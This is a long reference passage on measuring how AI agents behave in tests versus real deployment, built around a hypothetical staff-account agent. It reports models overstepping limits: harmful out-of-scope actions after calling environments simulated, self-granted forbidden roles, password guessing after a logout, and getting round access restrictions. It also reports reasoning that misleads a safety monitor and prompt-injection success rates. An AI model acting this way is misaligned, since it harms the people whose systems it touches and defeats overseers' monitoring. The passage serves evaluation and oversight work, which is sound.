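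Newer models take harmful actions less often in tests, but they still take them. Anthropic built a simulated version of the cybersecurity tasks in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was fake, so the results don't show whether they would stop at a real system or mistake it for another simulation. The automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

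### Searching transcripts

The easiest check is to search the records of test runs for statements about testing, but searching only for "test" and "simulated" will miss many of them. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. For the staff console, the company should also search for phrases such as "demo account", "dummy data" and "part of the task", and have a person read a sample of the runs in which the search finds nothing.

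If an agent never mentions a test in its transcript, that doesn't show it took the test for real use. It may have recognised the test without saying so, or it may never have considered the question. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test, and they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

The agent's written text can also be incomplete. Anthropic used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested that the model registered those surroundings as real, although the model's own text expressed no such doubt. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces made-up explanations.

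If a model does the searching, the agent's reasoning can mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no harm was possible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of them. The company should therefore have its model judge decide from the actions alone whether the agent did anything wrong, and only then read the agent's reasoning for an explanation.

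### Varying the signs of realism

The company can test whether suspicion changes the agent's behaviour by running the same tasks in two versions of the test account. One has staff with names like "Test User 14", identical creation dates and a web address containing the word "sandbox". The other has ordinary names, an uneven history and a neutral web address. Both versions should have the same number of similar names, and each task should be equally difficult in both.

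Suppose the company runs a task 100 times in each version, and the agent can finish the task only by giving itself a higher role, which its instructions forbid.

| | Obvious test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mentions a test | 40 | 5 |
| Agent gives itself the role | 6 | 15 |

The agent breaks the rule 9 percentage points more often in the realistic version, with a 95% interval from just under 1 point to about 17. The testers chose the version for each run, so this difference is evidence that the cues changed the agent's behaviour. Sorting the runs by the agent's statements could not provide that evidence.

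This is still an effect of the cues, and only indirectly an effect of belief. If the cues worked entirely by changing whether the agent suspected a test, and the agent always voiced its suspicion, then suspicion prevented the violation in about 26% of the runs where its suspicion changed ($0.09 / 0.35$). Both assumptions are doubtful, because the agent may have had suspicions in the realistic version that it didn't mention, or may have found the work harder there for some other reason.

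Testers need to record an agent's actions as well as its statements. Realistic cues had a large effect on Mythos 5's statements but almost none on its actions, so a tester who measured only statements would have concluded that the cues had fixed the problem.

### Varying the instruction

The company can also keep the account the same and change one sentence of the instructions. It might leave out any mention of the setting in one set of runs, tell the agent in a second set that the account is a test account, and ask it in a third to treat every record as belonging to a real employee.

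Lynch and colleagues used this kind of design to test model judges. They gave each judge records of an AI agent that had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the agent had complied. The correct answer was always no. One version of the prompt said that records marked "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, and another said the same of records marked "compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4% of cases with the first version and 3.3% with the second. The records were identical, so the stated purpose must have caused most of the difference. A company that uses a model judge should avoid telling it how its verdict will be used.

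The position of an instruction also affects whether the model follows it. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the harmful action, it stopped in 40%. Removing one employee's access takes only a few steps, but an agent doing this for everyone who left in a month will take hundreds. The company should test whether the agent still follows its limits late in such runs, and consider repeating those limits before the agent starts on each employee.

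### Comparing with real use

Another approach is to make the test so much like real use that the agent can't tell the difference. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of tests more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic relied partly on pilot use by its own staff and partly on sandboxes that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. The results looked good, though Mowshowitz doubted that this solved the problem. Anthropic says in the report that the signs of awareness appeared to affect behaviour only modestly but were worth watching.

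If an agent can't distinguish a sandbox from real use, recognising the sandbox can't be the reason it behaves well there. But it is hard to show that an agent can't tell the difference. Testers could give the model a mix of sandbox and real records and ask which are which, where guessing would be right half the time. A high score wouldn't show that the agent will notice the difference while it works. Mythos 5 could identify most real results when Anthropic asked about them separately, but still treated them as simulated during its task. And even if a model scored near 50% on short extracts, it might still recognise the sandbox during a long run.

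Convincing sandboxes can also make an agent less careful in real use. If it has learned that realistic systems are often simulated, it may treat a live console as another simulation. Sandbox results are therefore reassuring only if the agent behaves well without first determining whether its actions have real consequences.

The company can compare its test runs with the live runs that an administrator approves step by step, and with tests built from records of use. It should count how often the agent mentions a test in each, and check whether the agent asks for help, respects refusals and reports failures at similar rates. If the agent calls the live console a sandbox, the company should look into why, even if the agent has done nothing wrong so far. The cause may be the system prompt that Anthropic's computer-use tool adds, which describes the machine as sandboxed. The company can add a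 line to the prompt saying that changes in the console affect real employees, then check whether the agent stops calling it a sandbox and whether its actions change.

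## Estimating how often a behaviour will occur in use

In the realistic version of the company's test account, the agent gave itself a forbidden higher role in 15 of 100 runs. The rate in its actual work may differ, because the testers built the task so that the agent could finish only by breaking the rule, and few real account tasks are like that. Any rate from a simulator depends on the situations the test's designers chose, which may not match those that come up at work.

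Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 5 uses about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios. Of these, 163 continue real work sessions, selected because they gave the model a good opportunity to undermine the company. Anthropic says the absolute scores reflect this mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports OpenAI figures showing a large difference between how often GPT-5.4 produced forbidden content on hard prompts and how often it did so in ordinary ChatGPT use after release. The hard prompts were chosen because they had made models misbehave before.

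| Content | Hard prompts | Ordinary use, per 100,000 responses | Hard-prompt rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single factor converts the first column of figures into the second. The hard prompts also produced no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, although it occurred about once per 9,000 responses in use. These are chat results, so they can't be used to correct a screen agent's scores, but the same problem affects any test whose designers pick the situations.

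### Combining situations

To estimate how often a behaviour will occur, the company needs to know how often each relevant situation arises and how often the agent misbehaves in it:

$$F = \sum_i n_i m_i$$

Here $F$ is the expected number of incidents a month, $n_i$ is the number of times situation $i$ arises in use, and $m_i$ is the share of those times that the agent misbehaves. Testers can use a simulator to estimate $m_i$, but only for situations they thought to include. The simulator gives no information about $n_i$.

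Suppose the agent will handle 1,000 account tasks a month, and the company has these figures for how often it gives itself a forbidden role:

| Situation | Tasks a month | Rate in the test | Expected incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role is sufficient | 960 | 0% | 0 |
| The role is too low, but an administrator can make the change | 30 | 4% | 1.2 |
| The agent can finish only by giving itself a higher role | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
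| Total | 1,000 | | 2.7 |

The expected rate is 0.27% of tasks, so the 15% from the test was more than 50 times too high as a forecast. But the total could also be too low, because the first situation is so common that a true rate of 0.5% there, instead of zero, would add 4.8 incidents a month, more than the other two situations combined. The company therefore needs to know how much confidence to place in a result of zero.

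### When the agent never fails in the test

Suppose the company also tests for wrongful deletions. In 300 simulated runs, the agent has a chance to delete an account that it should only disable, and it never does. If its true rate of wrongful deletion is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

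$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

An agent that completes 300 test runs without deleting the wrong account might still do so up to about 1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives this figure, which approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

If 1,000 such occasions arise each month in use and the live rate matches the simulated one, the bound implies an average of at most 10 wrongful deletions a month. If the live rate is twice the simulated one, the average could be as high as 20. The company would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one deletion a month, again assuming that the rates match.

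The bound accounts only for sampling error. It does not account for differences between the test account and the live console, deletions that the validator misses, or an agent that behaves better because it recognises a test.

The estimate also depends on the runs being independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given task, the company has only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then about 9.5%, or 95 deletions a month.

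As with the deceptive web pages, only runs in which the agent had a real chance to make the mistake should count towards the 300.

### Unwanted actions in simulated workplaces

*ST-WebAgentBench*, by IBM researchers, was an early attempt to measure how often agents break workplace rules. It attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in a code-hosting service, a shop's administration console and a customer-records system. The rules require agents, for example, to ask before deleting a record, to stay out of certain pages and not to invent data. Agents receive the rules with every observation.

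The drop mentioned earlier, from 24.3% to 15.0% when only runs that obeyed every rule counted, is an average across three agents that all used GPT-4o.

The size of the fall is a poor guide to which agent is safest. The strongest agent dropped from about 34% to 20%, while WebVoyager's agent dropped only from 12.8% to 10.3%. The researchers explain that WebVoyager's agent seldom got far enough for the rules to matter. In the formula, it had a low $n_i$, which would rise if it used a better model.

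The share of tasks the agents completed without breaking a rule also fell, from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on those with five or more. If rule violations are ignored, the agents completed about the same share of both, so the drop came from having more rules to break. This matters for a staff console, where dozens of rules may apply to one account.

About 70% of the violations involved acting without consent or departing from the instructions, for instance by inventing data. This doesn't show which violations would be most common at work, because the designers decided how many rules of each kind to include and where to place them. A simulated user approved every request the agents made, so the benchmark tests whether an agent asks for permission but not whether it accepts a refusal.

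Results for newer models are more encouraging but harder to turn into a forecast. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests. These actions include unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra produced roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Half as many could mean 5 instead of 10 or 500 instead of 1,000, so a company can use this comparison to choose a model but not to estimate how many incidents to expect.

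### Safety tests with safeguards on and off

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 gives rates for attacks on agents that operate a screen. In these attacks, somebody plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The results below are for models with extended reasoning switched on.

| | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on |
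|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop: successful attacks | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Desktop: scenarios with any success | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser: successful attacks | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser: scenarios with any success | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards made a much bigger difference in the browser tests, but they were also stronger there. On the desktop, they inspected incoming content for planted instructions. In the browser, a classifier could also stop the agent from taking dangerous actions.

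The average success rate in the desktop results hides large differences between scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and every success against Opus 5 came from a single scenario. With safeguards off, about 15 of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded, or 7.5%, compared with an average of 0.54% across all 14. A company whose console resembled the vulnerable scenario would face a much higher risk than the average suggests.

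The browser results, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded with safeguards on, also need an upper bound. Opus 5 faced 1,290 attacks, ten in each of 129 scenarios. If all of them were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario probably resemble one another, so it is safer to count scenarios. By that count, ten attempts might still produce at least one success in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

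Anthropic says the simulated attackers could refine their attacks against the test scenarios and try many times without anyone noticing, which real attackers usually can't do. The success rates per attack are therefore probably higher than in real use. Forecasting incidents also requires an estimate of how many planted instructions the agent will encounter. An agent that reads only an internal staff directory may encounter almost none, while one that also opens employees' email will encounter more.

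The company should also check which safeguards its own agent will have. The browser tests ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, and a company that connects the model to its console through its own software may not get the same protection.

A separate test measured whether models refuse harmful requests from their own users, such as compiling information about private individuals. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 refused in 93.75% of cases across 112 tasks, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8. If a company's employees made two such requests a month and the agent complied with 6.25% of them, the company could expect about one incident every eight months. The figure of two requests a month is a guess, because a benchmark can't measure how often employees will make them.

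### Trial use, logs and incident reports

The company's own records are the best source for how often situations arise. Before the agent has handled anything, the company can go through a year of IT requests and count how often an administrator lacked the role a task required, or how often a manager wrote "remove this person" without making clear whether to disable or delete the account.

To learn how the agent behaves in those situations, the company can run a trial in which an administrator must approve each change. As in the paired comparison, the company should count all the changes the agent proposes, not just those the administrator approves, because an administrator may pay less attention after approving several hundred correct changes in a row.

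Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 before release, along with some test runs, and found attempts to get round network restrictions or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an account task may take fifty. If the rate were 0.01% and incidents were spread evenly, about 0.5% of tasks would include one, or five a month for a company with 1,000 tasks a month. The staff-account agent does different work, so this calculation shows only how much the rate depends on whether it is measured per completion or per task.

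The monitoring also found a situation that the company should add to its tests. During one evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service. It tried guessing passwords and eventually got back in another way. Sessions often expire on the staff console, and the fault tests described earlier measured only whether the agent still finished its task, not how it regained access.

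Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model designed to work unsupervised for long periods revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, and got round restrictions on outside access to do so.

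OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines whole sessions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It doesn't say how many sessions that covers, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

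Incident reports have the same weakness. They describe events that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, but not how often nothing went wrong. They are useful for revealing situations that testers overlooked, which the company can then count in its own logs.

### Tests rebuilt from real sessions

Testers can also draw their situations from records of actual use instead of inventing them. OpenAI researchers wrote about such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues tested a version on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

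1. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. Another model counts the responses that show each kind of unwanted behaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
4. After release, the researchers make the same count on real conversations with the new model and compare it with the forecast.

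With random sampling, situations appear about as often as they do in use, so the testers don't have to estimate each $n_i$ separately. The rebuilt conversations also look like real use to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all runs from conventional tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 incidents would typically mean between 7 and 15. The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, compared with 7 using the hard prompts.

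But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues say this was partly because many rates hardly changed. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service, not to changes in what users asked for. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulator therefore still needs to be checked even when the tests use real conversations.

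Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead used another model to simulate the responses to the agent's commands in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. They gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services.

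To check the simulation's realism, the researchers asked another model, the judge, to pick the real ending to a session from a real and a simulated one. It picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra material, that figure was 11.6%. However, the researchers had adjusted their simulator over several rounds to pass this test, and both the simulator and the judge used GPT-5.4. A person or a different model might notice differences that the judge missed.

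None of this work involved agents that operate screens, so the company can't assume the same accuracy, but it can still copy the design. It would draw 300 requests at random from the past three months and recreate each person's record in the vendor test account as it was when the request arrived, with an invented name. The agent would then carry out each request in full. This would have an advantage over the Codex study, because the console's own software, rather than a model, would respond to each click.

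### What the records leave out

Privacy rules keep some sessions out of any such sample. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Their forecasts apply best to the conversations that remained. At the company, the personnel department might withhold requests about employees under investigation, where a wrongful deletion could destroy evidence. Replacing names can also remove the difficulty being tested, so if two employees share the name Tom Barlow, their replacement names need to match too.

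Some incidents leave no obvious trace. The console logs every deletion, and a person can check each one against the original request, but nobody may notice that the agent read a file it had no reason to open. If the company relies on a monitoring program to find such cases, it should measure how many the program misses. Suppose the program flags two violations in a month, and catches 8 when tested on 20 recorded runs with known violations. If it also catches 40% of violations in real use, about five occurred that month.

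Rare failures may not appear in the sample. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For rare but severe harms, testers still have to construct the dangerous situation, then estimate separately how often it arises.

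Records also go out of date. The typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single GPT-5 model was in use than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. If the company's supplier updates the model, or the company rewrites the agent's instructions, the 300 clean runs come from an earlier version of the agent. The company then needs to measure the agent's behaviour again, but it can keep its counts of how often each situation arises.

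People choose which tasks to give the agent, and this is the hardest problem to see in the records. During a trial, administrators may handle unclear requests and cases involving senior managers themselves, and leave the agent the easy ones. If only 5 of the agent's 1,000 monthly tasks are unclear, and it proposes a wrongful deletion in 4% of those, the company can expect one such proposal every five months. If staff come to trust the agent and send it 50 unclear requests a month, the company can expect two a month, even though the rate for unclear requests is still 4%.

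The company can reduce this bias by assigning trial tasks to the agent at random, while an administrator still approves each change. If the agent then handles 1,000 occasions without proposing a wrongful deletion, the upper bound falls to about 0.3%, or three a month. The company would no longer have to guess how much worse the agent does outside the simulator, because those occasions arose on the live console in their natural proportions.

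## Stating the gap in an evaluation report

The people who decide whether to release the staff-account agent probably won't have run its tests, so they will rely on a written evaluation. A single score could mislead them, because the agent passed 87% of tasks in the test account but scored about 15 points lower on the same tasks on the live console. They need both figures and enough detail about the tests to judge what else might differ in use.

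### What existing guidance covers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for tests of agents, covering task design, scoring accuracy and the reporting of results. The researchers applied it to ten well-known benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. None of the ten met every reporting item, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

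The checklist covers the simulator's state well, but it has no items on deployment conditions.

| What a reader needs to know | What the checklist requires |
|---|---|
| Whether each run starts clean | Testers clear everything left by earlier tasks |
| Whether the environment stays the same | Testers freeze it when they release the benchmark |
| Whether the score reflects side effects | The validator also checks stored data that the task shouldn't change |
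| How much the known flaws matter | The report describes their effect and estimates its size |
| Whether chance could explain a result | The report includes a measure of statistical significance |
| Whether the agent has the permissions and safeguards it will have in use | No item |
| Whether the agent took the test for real use | No item |
| How the agent does on the live system | No item |

These omissions are understandable, because the people who build a benchmark can't know where others will deploy the agents they test on it. A company that tests its own agent knows where the agent will be deployed, so it can report on all three.

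Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that keep changing. They found that changes to live sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, and they estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that estimate holds only if the agent would pass all 13 tasks once they were repaired. Freezing the environment prevents this kind of error, but a report on a frozen test should give the date of the copy so that readers can judge how much the live system may have changed since.

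The checklist also recommends reporting how a trivial agent would score. In τ-bench's airline tasks, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible and the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them. The staff-console tests include similar tasks, such as a request to disable a senior administrator whose account the agent's role can't change. If 6 of 60 tasks were impossible and the validator checked only stored records, an agent that did nothing would score 10%. The validator should therefore also check what the agent tells the manager.

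Government guidance is newer and mostly less specific to agents. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agents, and one of its three parts concerns analysing and reporting results. The draft is intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including companies that deploy it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers NIST to research on agent reliability.

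The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on NIST's draft. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. One of the document's design principles is external validity, which means that a test should match the conditions of actual use as far as is practical. However, the document excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results from its scope. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft, Zhu and colleagues' checklist and a few other sources.

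The network's document also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. This requirement is for developers of the most capable models, so it wouldn't apply to a company testing an agent on its own console.

A later NIST draft, AI 200-2, is closer to what the company needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations instead of relying on a standard test. NIST accepted comments until 6 October 2026, so companies can't yet treat it as a settled standard.

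### How two developers describe their tests

On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 70.57% for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither score is the percentage of tasks the agent finished.

The Opus 5 system card gives many of the details a reader needs. Anthropic ran the tasks on an Ubuntu virtual machine with a 1080p screen and a limit of 500 actions, used Opus 4.8 to grade the tasks that needed a model's judgment, and averaged five runs. The card also says that, unless otherwise noted, results come from the final version of the model with safeguards on.

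The weak point is the description of the score. Anthropic calls it a "first-attempt success rate", which sounds like the share of tasks completed. Steel, a software vendor that keeps a public leaderboard, lists it as a partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed. Anthropic's comparison figure for Opus 4.8, 55.7%, supports Steel's reading because it is close to the 54.8% partial score that the benchmark's builders measured and far above the 20.6% of tasks that the model completed.

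Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, ran Opus 5 separately. Steel reports that Opus 5 got a partial score of 68.31% and a completion rate of 31.43% in that run. Opus 5 probably finishes about three in ten long tasks, but a reader who mistook Anthropic's figure for a completion rate would think it finishes seven.

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra reached its score "in latency simulations", at roughly 40 minutes per task. According to Steel, the score covers only the tasks that run offline, from an August release of the benchmark, and is the best at any effort setting. The two scores behind Astra's 2-point lead over Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 therefore cover different sets of tasks and were chosen in different ways. OpenAI's own table lists Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline tasks.

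Steel also lists a score of 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is the best of three runs. Picking the best run raises a score even if the agent is no better. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will be about 1.7 points above the true average. That is nearly as large as the difference between Astra's score and Opus 5's, so a report should state the number of runs and whether the score is their average or their best.

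The two developers also treat safeguards differently in some safety tests. Anthropic reported the results of attacks on Opus 5's screen use with safeguards on and off, which shows how much the safeguards contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use difficult prompts and leave out system-level safeguards to check the model's own behaviour. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

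Both companies have corrected system cards after publication. On 9 September, six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside evidence that the model recognised tests.

In February, Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.6 card by changing every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". Readers need the version to interpret a score, because agents do far better on OSWorld-Verified's short tasks than on OSWorld 2.0's long ones.

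The Opus 5 card has better examples of disclosure for other tests. Anthropic tested several agents working together using a pre-release configuration without safety classifiers, and it says the scores are useful for comparing set-ups but not as absolute measures of performance.

For Toolathlon, a test of agents that act by calling software functions, Anthropic used a fixed snapshot of the financial data and explained why its scores were about 3 points higher than those on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard had counted runs that produced no record as failures. There were 8 such runs out of 324 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 4.8. Readers can use these counts to recalculate the scores with or without those runs.

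A report can state a limit on scope very briefly. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) says that the model is mainly for web browsers and that Google hasn't yet optimised it for controlling an operating system. A company that wanted an agent for desktop software would know at once that it needed other evidence.

### A gap statement for the staff console

The form below was compiled for this reference and is not a published standard. It draws on the checklist, the system cards and AppSim-Bench's practice of listing what its simulated apps leave out. It adds the live comparison, the agent's apparent beliefs and the direction of any bias. The entries use the results for the invented console, with a few new details such as dates and a release number.

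| Field | Entry for the staff-account agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the live console, the agent proposes the correct changes for about 75% of routine requests about one employee |
| Environment, version and date | Vendor test account and live console, both release 14.2; 60 tasks attempted in each, 14–25 September 2026 |
| What was real and what was simulated | Real: the console's software and access rules, plus the live directory in the live runs. Simulated: every employee whose account needed changing. In the test account, the mail, payroll and door-badge systems were stand-ins |
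| Starting state and reset | About 4,000 invented staff, with as many similar names as the live directory has. Testers compared full exports before and after each run and reversed every difference. One run started from the wrong state; testers repeated it and the agent passed |
| Known omissions | The file-sharing service, requests about employees under investigation, and batches of more than one employee |
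| Scoring and its error | A program compared the proposed changes and final records with the required result. It wrongly failed 2 of 60 live runs. A person checked 10 live passes and found no errors, but as many as a quarter of the passes could still be wrong |
| Differences between the tested and released agent | Same model, instructions, role and screenshot size. An administrator approved every change in the live tests. After release, the company plans to require approval only for deletions and role changes |
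| What the agent was told and appeared to believe | Its tool's system prompt calls the machine sandboxed. In a task that tempted it to break a rule, it mentioned a test in 5 of 100 runs with realistic data and 40 of 100 with obvious test data. Nobody has searched the live records for such statements |
| Live evidence | Test account 88.3%, live 75.0%. Gap 13.3 points, 95% interval about 2 to 24, after correcting three results; 15 points before. Wrongful deletions and forbidden role changes: not measured |
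| Likely direction of bias | The test account overstates task success. It probably understates how often the agent breaks a rule when tempted |
| Claims not supported | That the agent is safe without approval, that it will complete the same request correctly every time, or that a departing employee loses access to systems outside the console |
| Events that require a retest | A new model or new instructions, a wider role, a console update that affects accounts or permissions, a change in the requests staff send, or any change to the wrong person's account |

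The claim uses the live score because it is better evidence about live use. The live test had only 60 tasks, so the score's 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The company's earlier forecast from its fault tests, 90.3%, is above that interval. The forecast covered four kinds of fault but not similar names, the most common cause of live failures that the reviewer identified. The forecast can go in an annex as a record of what the simulator missed, but it shouldn't support the claim.

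If the company had no live results, it should write "not measured" and base the claim only on the test account. A blank field could suggest that the gap was zero. The company also shouldn't borrow another study's figure. *MobileGym*'s small gaps, for example, came from a different agent using phone apps.

The statement should also say that the interval covers only the variation between similar sets of tasks. Generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between tasks, can help to measure that variation. NIST's AI 800-3 illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods, but they can't correct for tasks missing from the test.

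A test result can be biased in different directions for different claims. If the realistic version of the test account still contained a few signs of a test, the agent might give itself a forbidden role more often in the same situation on the live console than the 15% rate measured in the test. But that rate is far too high as an estimate for all requests. The statement should therefore give the direction of bias for each claim and specify which requests the rate covers.

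Validators sometimes fail correct runs, but they also pass incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's scoring overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because its model judge accepted an empty answer to a question marked as having no answer. The staff-console reviewer therefore checked ten passes as well as the failures, but ten is a small sample. If many of the unchecked passes were wrong, the live score would be lower than 75%.

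Filling in the form can reveal a problem with the release plan. The company wants to let the agent disable accounts without approval, but the agent chose the wrong one of two people with similar names in at least four of the 60 live runs. The statement also lists safety without approval as an unsupported claim. The company should either keep approval for disabling accounts or fix the agent's confusion of similar names and repeat the live test.

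### Rewriting three overstated claims

Suppose a draft of the evaluation says: "The agent is safe for account administration." The evidence supports something much narrower:

> The agent proposed the correct changes in 45 of 60 live tasks involving fictional employees (75%, 95% interval 63% to 84%). It chose the wrong person in at least four of the other 15, so an administrator should approve every change.

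The new version gives a rate and a condition for use, whereas "safe" leaves out which errors the testers looked for, how often they occurred and who would catch them. The wording is "at least four" because nobody reviewed the causes of the five failures that occurred in both the test account and the live console. A later test could also show that 75% is wrong, which would be hard to do for "safe" because almost any result could fit some meaning of the word.

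The draft also says: "The agent never deletes an account that it should only disable." The company could replace this with:

> In 300 runs in the test account, the agent could have deleted an account it should only have disabled, and it never did. If the runs were independent, the true rate of such deletions there could still be as high as about 1%. The company has not measured the rate on the live console.

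Writing "never" turns a result about 300 runs into a claim about every future run. The sentence has to include the number of runs, because the original wording would fit 30 clean runs as well as 3,000. It also has to keep the words "could have deleted", which show that the console would have allowed the mistake.

The third claim, "The agent respects its permissions," is worse than overstated, because the company's own results contradict it. The evidence supports this version:

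> When the agent could finish a task only by giving itself a role that its instructions forbade, it did so in 15 of 100 runs in the test account. About 10 of the 1,000 requests it will receive each month are of this kind.

The original sentence was wrong, and it was also ambiguous. "Permissions" could mean the console's settings, which the agent stayed within, or the company's instructions, which it broke.

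The new version gives both the rate and the number of requests, so readers can tell whether 15% applies to all of the agent's work. If the company also publishes its estimate of 2.7 incidents a month for all requests, it should say that this estimate assumes the agent never breaks the rule on ordinary requests.

### Objections to publishing a gap statement

Twelve fields are a lot to read, and many system cards are already very long. The one for Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. A manager with ten minutes to make a decision won't read another table, however useful it is to the testers. The company can put the full statement in an annex and publish a paragraph such as this:

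> In September 2026 the company tested the agent on 60 requests involving fictional employees on its live console. The agent proposed the correct changes in 45 of them, and scored 13 points higher on the same tasks in a test account. It sometimes chose the wrong person, so an administrator approves every change. The company has not measured how often the agent would wrongly delete an account in live use. It will repeat the tests if the model, its instructions or the console's account settings change.

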